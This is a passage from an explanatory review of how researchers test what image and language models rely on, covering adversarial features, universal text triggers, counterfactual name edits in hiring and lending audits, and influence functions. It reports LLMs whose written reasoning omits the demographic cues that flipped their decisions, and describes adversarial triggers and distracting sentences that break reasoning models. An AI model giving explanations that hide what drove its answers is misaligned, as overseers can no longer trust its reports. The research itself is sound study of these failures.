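In the version with a fixed target class, the original class determines the new label. If every dog is labeled "frog", for example, a model that learned to associate a dog's visible shape with that label would classify dogs in the test set as frogs. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the new model often relied on the faint patterns, even though the visible shapes predicted the training labels perfectly.

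Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but "non-robust". For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1, they define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary changes every image, within the limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the adversary can lower every value by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

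Ilyas and colleagues also used adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst small changes to its training images so that it learns to classify them correctly. They then built new training images that reproduced only the features in that model's last layer before the output. A model that received ordinary training on these filtered images resisted some adversarial changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that this resistance was limited when they repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using a search that could change each color value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The adversarially trained model classified 61.6% of the altered photographs correctly, while the model trained on the filtered images classified only 2.0% correctly. They also found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

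Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a classifier uses any signal that predicts the label, and that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to it than an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. They also concluded that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

The patterns predict the label on new photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that they are spurious. The fine texture of fur, for instance, could be a good sign of a dog. People may also be able to perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, describes a study that asked people which label a computer was most likely to give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label at rates well above chance.

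### Adversarial samples that carry no useful feature

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, with answers from the original team. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that visible features explain part of the result for random target classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrated the problem with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The search can move this feature toward the target class by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse it. Photographs labeled "cat" then have values of 1.1 (the real cats) and −0.9 (the dogs), which average 0.1 if there are equally many of each. Photographs labeled "dog" average −0.1. A new model can learn to tell cats from dogs from this small difference.

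Goh measured the leak by training a linear model on only the features that such small changes cannot reverse. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs was 23.5% after training on the version with random target classes and 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the version with fixed target classes. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for ImageNet. Whichever total is right, the 43.7% for fixed target classes is better evidence that models use faint patterns.

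Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering the photographs. He trained a model briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test, and used it to relabel all 50,000 training photographs. He then discarded the ones it had labeled correctly. A new model trained on the remaining 18,768 photographs, all mislabeled, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace interprets this as distillation, in which one model learns from another model's outputs.

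Engstrom and colleagues accept that reading and say it supports their view. If the first model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will classify a horse on grass as a frog, and the second model will learn the association from that mistake. This seems right, but a green background is visible to anyone. Good test accuracy after training on wrong labels therefore shows that the second model picked up useful features from the first. The evidence that some of these features are invisible comes from the small size of the changes and from the version with fixed target classes.

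Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 model while ten others that differed only in their random starting point still gave the correct class. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary search, when each color value could change by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The last two rows describe a new model trained on the altered photographs with fixed target classes.

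| | Ordinary search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs that fool the original model | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Altered photographs that fool a freshly trained model in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New model's accuracy on ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary photographs to which the new model gives the fixed wrong label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two searches fool the original model almost equally often, but only the ordinary search produces photographs from which a new model can learn the correct classes. A new model trained on Nakkiran's photographs relies on the visible shapes and gives them the wrong labels, as we would expect if the changes contained nothing useful. Many different changes can therefore alter the same prediction, and a researcher who finds one can't tell from its success whether it acts through a feature that matters on ordinary photographs.

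Even after the ordinary search, the new model followed the visible shapes more often (40.4%) than the faint patterns (23.7%). When Nakkiran instead limited the sum of the squared changes, the new model followed the patterns more often (33.2%) than the shapes (27.3%). Models' apparent preference for faint patterns therefore depends partly on which changes the search allows.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its output on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the wrong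 labels, so it is evidence of how the network was overfitted, not of which features predict the correct class.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed every adversarial sample uses a predictive feature, and they point to a footnote in the original paper. They claim that some do, so removing bugs from models will not get rid of adversarial samples. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, but they show that anyone who wants to know what a model relies on needs to test whether each sample uses a predictive feature.

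A related difficulty is that a single change can affect a mixture of features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructed features that combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. For example, suppose a feature is the sum of a visible shape, which contributes 1 or −1 to match the label, and a pixel pattern, which is near 0 in ordinary photographs but can be moved to −2 by a tiny change. The sum predicts the label well and the tiny change reverses it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from the shape. Engstrom and colleagues point out that such mixtures can't explain the result for fixed target classes, because the search would reverse only the useless part and a new model would learn to associate the visible shape with the wrong class. But a researcher with one adversarial sample and no retrained model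 doesn't have this evidence.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Crawford and colleagues propose a test for individual adversarial samples. They train four more models from different random starting points and measure how far an adversarial change moves their average output. The score is 0 if the average doesn't move, and 1 if it moves as far as the typical distance between two ordinary images from the two classes. They call samples with a score near 0 "adversarial bugs". On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, a sizeable share of the successful changes were bugs when the search could make only very small changes. When the limit on the size of the change was raised past a certain point, most of the changes also moved the other models' output.

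They also applied the variations used in training to the altered images: flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in color. After these changes, 95.1% of the samples from an ordinary search kept the wrong class. Of the samples designed not to fool other models, 3.9% kept the wrong class and 85.7% went back to the correct one. A worst case designed not to fool other models is weak evidence of how the model treats everyday images, because these variations usually undo it.

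The test assumes that models trained in the same way learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. If one hospital's network relied on a scanner mark that four retrained copies ignored, the test would mistakenly classify a change to that mark as a bug.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on five sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. A model trained only on the altered images reached 81.62% accuracy at detecting pneumonia in ordinary chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%. These figures average the accuracy on each class, so common classes don't count for more. The target classes were random, as in the version where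 Goh found a leak, so visible features may account for some of this accuracy.

Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on faint patterns. On the tissue images, the ordinary model scored higher, at 88.55% to 76.08%. When the test images were degraded by blurring, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary model averaged 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. The gap was wider on degraded retinal scans, where the ordinary model averaged 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. The exception was the pneumonia X-rays, where adversarial training didn't give the best result on degraded images.

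A pattern that predicts the label but disappears when an image is compressed could well come from the equipment, like the hospital cues that Zech and colleagues found. It could also be the fine texture of diseased tissue, which compression would blur. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't identify the pattern. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from independent sources.

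*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation in which the change may contain no single pattern to identify. Superposition means that a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Strengthening one feature then also activates the features it overlaps with. Suppose a feature overlaps with a target feature by 0.1. Strengthening it by 0.05 raises the target by only 0.005, but if a search strengthens 200 such features at once, the target rises by 1. The change would look like noise because the 200 features have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

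Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Networks trained on rarer features used more superposition and were generally more vulnerable to adversarial changes. Adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, so they measured how well a separate tool could reconstruct the network's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, as would be expected if they had less superposition, but this evidence is indirect.

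Their account would also explain the relabeling experiment. The altered images would contain fragments of many useful features, enough for a new model to learn from. In that case, there would be no single feature behind a successful change for an analyst to identify.

### Whether the gradient points to the features in use

Most searches follow the input gradient, so it matters whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones the model uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by ranking each image's pixels by gradient size. They made one copy of the data that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another that kept only the lowest-ranked, setting all other pixels to zero. They then trained a new model on each copy and subtracted the second model's accuracy from the first's.

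For ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels. This means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new model than those with the largest. But simpler networks gave a positive difference on photographs of house numbers, and for adversarially trained models, the pixels with large gradients were the more useful ones.

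A new model may learn from information in the pixels that the old model didn't use, so Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew which part determined the class. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same meaningless square in every image. The trained models classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they don't rely on the square by the definition used for the hospital tag. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary models and only the digit in adversarially trained ones.

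Shah and colleagues call this effect "feature leakage", and it appears to occur because the digit could have been in either place. For example, a model might add two numbers, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where each input has its signal in one position and 0 in the other. For the input (1, 0), both slopes are 1. The slope for the second position correctly predicts what would happen if a signal appeared there, but that position contributes nothing to the model's output of 1. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the gradients of ordinary models highlighted the digit and not the square. They also prove, for a simplified version of the task, that a very wide network can fit the data with equally large gradients in every block that might contain the signal, and zero gradients in blocks that never do.

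A hospital tag that appears in different corners of different X-rays could cause the same problem. The map for one patient might highlight an empty corner, and an adversarial search might draw a faint tag there. That would suggest that the network responds to tags, but not that a tag affected this patient's output.

Adversarially trained models give cleaner maps, but their training discourages reliance on the faint patterns. A clean map of such a model therefore can't explain the output of the ordinary model that a hospital has already installed.

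### Searches that delete or add words

In text, a search changes words, which people can read. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, a method that repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model for as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained. A model that answered questions about a passage gave the same answer, with higher confidence, when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did". People who saw such shortened inputs could not find enough information in them to support an answer.

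The model could reach this answer without the rest of the question, perhaps by using the passage alone, so the result does not establish that the model relies on "did". A one-word question is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence on such a question is poor evidence of how it processes full questions.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came closer to measuring reliance because they searched for words that change the output on many inputs at once. In one task, a model decided whether a second sentence follows from a first. When it did follow, the model was right 89.94% of the time, and adding a trigger to the second sentence cut this to 0.55%. The triggers also worked on models that the search had not used. One trigger was "nobody", which in the training data appeared mostly in second sentences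 that contradicted the first. This gives the analyst a specific feature and a plausible explanation of how the model learned it. But "nobody" can be legitimate evidence of a contradiction, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model used the word that way or relied on it regardless of context.

An irrelevant sentence avoids this ambiguity. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search on a cheaper language model to find irrelevant text that led to wrong answers on mathematics problems. They then added the text to problems for stronger models that reason step by step, including DeepSeek R1. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The remark should not affect the answer, so the models were clearly responding to something spurious, but it could be the topic or the presence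 of any extra sentence at the end. Because the search keeps the sentences that do the most harm, the increase also overstates the effect of a typical irrelevant remark.

Adversarial samples also work best as explanations when the change is readable. According to Anand and colleagues, an explanation must be small and made of understandable parts, and scores for hundreds of words are hard to interpret even when every word is clear. One changed word can meet both conditions, unlike a change spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph. However, changing a different word might have altered the output just as easily.

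## Experiments that edit one named feature

In a controlled edit, the experimenter picks the feature in advance, so nobody has to interpret a faint pattern or ask why a search chose that feature. Suppose a model approves one loan application and rejects another, and the only difference between them is a sentence about the applicant's religion. That finding applies only to that pair. To show that the model relies on religion in general, the experimenter needs many pairs and a way to separate the effect of religion from the effects of chance and of editing itself.

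### How to set up the test

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model relies on the applicant's gender. Its researchers first have to choose details that indicate gender and can be edited, such as the first name and pronouns. They take 1,000 applications and write two versions of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. The income, the debts and all the other words stay the same.

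These experiments also need control edits, which are changes that should make no difference, such as replacing "Anna" with "Laura". If this flips as many decisions as replacing "Anna" with "Paul", the flips come from randomness or from a sensitivity to names in general, not from gender.

If the model approves only the woman's version in 60 of 1,000 pairs, only the man's version in 30, and makes the same decision on both versions in the other 910, the average effect is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points in favor of women. The decision flips in 9% of pairs. Both numbers matter because if the split were 45 to 45, the average effect would be zero, but the decision would still flip in 9% of pairs. That could happen because the model answers at random in close cases, or because a woman's name helps some applicants and hurts others.

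McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 90 pairs with different decisions. If gender had no systematic effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would be about 0.002.

This looks convincing if gender is the only feature the researchers tested. But if they test 90 features that have no effect and accept any result with a probability below 0.05, they should expect four or five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of features, which gives about 0.0006 here, and the probability of the 60-to-30 split is too high to meet it. With 2,500 applications and the same proportions, the split would be 150 to 75, and its probability would be less than one in a million, well below the corrected threshold.

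### Sentence pairs that separate word overlap from meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this kind of design on models that predict whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models predicted yes whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. This shortcut works well on MNLI, the 392,702 sentence pairs they trained the models on. It gives the correct answer for 2,158 of the pairs with complete overlap and the wrong answer for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a separate shortcut about negation.

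"The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The last two sentences contain the same words, so they overlap equally with the first. A model that relies on word overlap alone has to give the same answer for both.

This reverses the loan experiment, because the spurious feature stays fixed while the proper one changes. McCoy and colleagues mention a test by Naik and colleagues that instead reduces the overlap, by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence. The addition doesn't affect the correct answer, but the phrase is unusual, so a model might also react to that.

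McCoy and colleagues called their test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. In half of the templates, the second sentence follows from the first. Some templates test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. A model that assumes this would wrongly conclude "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

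The vocabulary ruled out some other explanations. Every noun was a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so a model couldn't reject a sentence just because it described an implausible event. Every verb appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test required.

One of the four models was BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't follow, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Overall accuracy on HANS would hide this, since a model that always predicts that the second sentence follows scores 50%.

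The sentences are hard for people too. Online workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from the overlap shortcut.

Most of the models became very accurate on HANS when they were retrained on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs. This suggests that they had failed mainly because MNLI contained so little evidence against the shortcut. However, the added examples could teach a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because it had learned from the remaining passive examples that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

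### Grammar as a cue to the subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a feature that few people would notice, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries often have this pattern in the training data, a model could learn to answer any question with the pattern by naming a country, whatever the words mean. In one example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

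To test whether models can learn such an association, the researchers trained OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so only the grammar indicated the type of fact.

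They then edited the wording in several ways and tested each version in the fact's own pattern and in a pattern from another subject. For instance, a fact about a country might appear in the pattern for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for the model at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | 7B, own pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other pattern |
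|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Moving a fact to another subject's pattern cut the larger model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40, although the fact was the same. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference within the fact's own pattern, so the model relied little on the stated relation between the two names. But random words in the right pattern brought accuracy down to 0.13, so grammar alone wasn't enough for a correct answer.

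These results show that a model can learn to rely on grammar. To find out whether existing models do, Shaib and colleagues used instructions from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. On a sentiment classification task, they compared in-domain and cross-domain accuracy using versions of the instructions with synonyms. Accuracy fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. For Llama-4-Maverick, it was 0.33 in both cases.

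This evidence is weaker because of how the researchers defined the two groups. They didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which examples, so they called a pattern in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and cross-domain if it did not. If the original wording failed, for whatever reason, a version with synonyms will probably fail too, so this definition creates part of the gap between the groups.

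Shaib and colleagues expect a model that relies on grammar to still do well in-domain with antonyms and random words. OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which is closer to what they expect from a model that relies on particular words. It was also the only model they could confirm had trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models.

### Names and other personal details

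Economists have long sent employers identical résumés under different names to measure discrimination. The same experiment is much faster with a language model, since a researcher can submit thousands of pairs in a day. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés from information technology and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. They found that the result depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

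With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. When the prompt included information about Meta, the gap for one of the four, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back.

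Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version for the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Editing a feature can flip few of such a model's decisions, so a small effect is weak evidence of how much the model relies on that feature.

All the observed gaps favored Black candidates and women. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases were not the main cause.

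The direction of the effect varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models with more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White candidates 2.12 points more often and men 1.92 points more often. Models from 2024 onward favored women or showed no gender gap. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap changed to 0.61 points in favor of Black candidates in 2024 and had disappeared by 2026. The results of auditing one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

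Some careful studies find no significant effect of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model was asked for a rating or a ranking had effects as large as the demographic ones. These audits suggest that reliance on names varies with the model and the prompt, so a bank or employer would have to test its own system with its own instructions.

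*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a similar test on grading, in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student texts with different student profiles. The scores changed with cues about race, socioeconomic status and education. They also changed with the order of the prompts in a conversation, so a tester should start a new conversation for each version.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the profile and varies the writing style instead. This is more realistic, since a teacher would rarely tell a grading program a student's background. But the analyst then has to decide when style should affect the grade. Style has no bearing on whether a mathematical answer is correct, but it may be part of what an essay grade should measure.

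### Comparing the effect with the stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit features that affected the answer, so reading it can't safely replace experiments. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by changing inputs in ways that biased the model toward an answer. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), the model's explanations shifted with the bias and sounded plausible, but never mentioned it.

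Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For the 63 résumés on which the demographic cue flipped the decision, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some of the 63 decisions might have flipped by chance, but chance wouldn't produce a consistent gap of that size.

An experiment can also start with a model's stated reason and then measure its effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deletes from a clinical question the concepts that a model cites when answering it, and checks whether the answer changes. A model may answer correctly but cite a concept whose removal doesn't change the answer. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since another symptom may point to the same diagnosis.

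*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more generally that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same prompt can produce different outputs. So a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can affect how well the model does the task. For example, Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasoning made the racial gap disappear. Researchers should therefore take the reasons and the decision from the same response, and repeat each comparison.

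### Letting a program propose the features

All of these experiments depend on someone thinking of the feature. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that proposes features, makes the edits and compares the effects with the stated reasons. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and lists features that might influence a decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's responses.
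2. A language model writes two versions of each input for each feature. Another model rejects features whose edits change too much else.
3. The system drops any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. It compares the decisions on the remaining pairs with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction. It starts with a small sample and adds more inputs in stages, so that it can drop hopeless features early.
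5. It reports a feature if the effect is significant and the tested model cites the feature in at most 30% of its responses to the pairs with different decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the system on seven models and three tasks. The table gives the largest effect reported for each type of feature.

| Task | Version that the models favored | Largest effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
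| Hiring | Women | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 3.7 |
| Loans | Correct English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| University admissions | Women | 6.0 |
| University admissions | Ethnic minorities | 5.8 |

The effect of religion appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

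Grok 4.1 Fast had few features on the list, partly because its responses mention them openly. One race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A short list is therefore not evidence that a model relies on fewer features. The system also counts calling a feature irrelevant as citing it, so a feature could be left off the list even if the model relied on it after calling it irrelevant.

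To check the system, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favor certain applicants and either hide this or state it openly. The system detected 34 of the 40 hidden cases and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. It missed six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the feature.

The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because the strict tests exclude borderline cases. But an effect is most likely to pass a strict test when chance has made it look larger, so the reported sizes could also be too high. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, they had a language model rewrite the edits three times. The direction of the effect stayed the same for all nine features tested, but one effect of gender was 2.0 points in two versions and 0.2 in the third.

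Another way to propose features is to count words in the training data. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this for SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 61.6% of the time, when guessing among three labels gives about 33%. Some words in the second sentence must therefore give the label away. To find them, Román Jaimes scored each two-word phrase w for each label l:

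score = log(number of times w occurs with l) × log(P(l given w) / P(l))

The second factor is zero if the phrase gives no information about the label. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps common phrases from dominating. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times with the label "contradiction" and never with another label, so it has a high score of 8.26. "In the" appears 33,127 times, but only 42% of these (about 13,900) have that label. Its score is about 2.2, although it would rank first without the logarithm.

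A high score shows only that a model could have used the phrase, so Román Jaimes built pairs of examples to test whether it did. For each pair, a language model rewrote the first sentence to change the correct label and left the second sentence, which contained the phrase, unchanged. The original model labeled both versions correctly in 63.5% of the pairs, compared with its ordinary accuracy of 89.4%. The study covers only one small model, and the method needs access to the training data, which few companies release.

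### Features that nobody proposes

In their résumé experiments, Karvonen and Marks tested only race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés and found that one model, QwQ-32B, also favored candidates with better Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

Automatic proposals reduce this problem, but they include only the features a language model generates, and they can vary from run to run. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their system five times on loan applications with the same model, it reported gender in all five runs but minority ethnicity in only two. The researchers suggest adding proposals from experts in the field. Word counts and adversarial searches could supply others, including features a person would find too odd to suggest.

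### Edits that change more than one feature

The Spanish result is also ambiguous, because better Spanish is a skill but may suggest that a candidate is Hispanic. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran control edits with French, German and Mandarin on four other models, using 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

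Edits can also produce inputs that are unlikely in practice. The pair about religion gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, and a model might respond to that unusual combination instead of the religion. The system's quality check removed 167 of the 260 features proposed for hiring, which suggests that clean edits are hard even for a capable language model.

The rewriting experiment with nine features shows why control edits matter. Four features had been significant in earlier runs, and their effects ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. The other five, which included basic office software skills and willingness to relocate, had effects of 0.9 to 3.1 points. Some of these effects may reflect real preferences, since employers care about skills. But if almost any such edit can move the acceptance rate by two points, a two-point effect from a demographic cue is hard to attribute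 to demographics.

One remedy is to signal the same feature in several ways. To signal gender, Arcuschin and colleagues' system changed first names, changed pronouns, and added phrases such as "male Director". An effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from some other property of a particular name.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) write down a causal model of how a text is produced. If gender affects work experience in the causal model, for example, changing the gender also changes the experience before a language model writes the new text. This measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through experience, rather than the effect of the word alone. The result depends on how accurate the assumed causal model is, but readers can see what the edit was supposed to change.

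### Cues that repeat the same information

An experiment can also miss a model's reliance on a feature when more than one part of the input indicates that feature. Suppose a model favors a candidate if either the name or the college suggests that the candidate is Black. If the résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, changing the name has no effect. A researcher who edits only names would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on race.

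Karvonen and Marks showed that models do use such cues. They added membership in a college alumni group to résumés without identifying details. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. Models again favored the candidates whose affiliation suggested that they were Black, those from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other ways, so this edit alone doesn't isolate race.

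To deal with this, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal activity instead of the résumé. Using a separate set of texts, they found the direction in which this activity differed between Black and White people, and did the same for gender. They then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along these directions. This greatly reduced the effect of the colleges, which is good evidence that race was involved. The method requires access to the inside of the model. Researchers who can see only inputs and outputs can instead change the name and the college separately and then together. If only the joint edit has an effect, either cue alone was enough to produce the original output.

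### Effects that don't carry over

Arcuschin and colleagues took three features that had mattered in one task and tested them in the others. Both a feature's effect and how often responses mentioned it varied with the task. Correct English raised loan approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models, whose responses rarely mentioned it. In hiring, its effect was 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's responses cited it. A formal tone helped with loans but had no significant effect in hiring.

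This makes a negative result particularly easy to misread. If Karvonen and Marks had stopped at their simple prompt, they would have reported that the models hardly responded to race. They recommend tests that resemble how the model is actually used, but their own prompts usually left out the detailed job description that any real employer would provide.

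## Studies that trace predictions to training examples

Unlike a controlled edit, which starts with a named feature, an influence function ranks whole training examples, and a person has to work out what the top ones have in common. This was easiest in an early case study where the researchers had created the problem themselves.

### Four children in a hospital data set

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a hospital would readmit a patient within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, such as age group, length of stay and test results. Only 24 of the patients were children under 10, and hospitals had readmitted three of them. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21 from the training data, so three of the four remaining children were readmissions. The resulting model misclassified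 many children in the test set.

Inspecting the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then randomly picked a misclassified child and calculated every training patient's influence on the loss for that child. Each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children had raised the loss, and the fourth had lowered it.

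The four children might have shared features other than age, so Koh and Liang calculated how fast the test loss would change as each feature of these training examples changed. They found that the child marker contributed significantly to the size of the scores. The analysis therefore identified a feature as well as examples. The result was easier to interpret because every feature in this data set has a name, unlike a single pixel in an X-ray.

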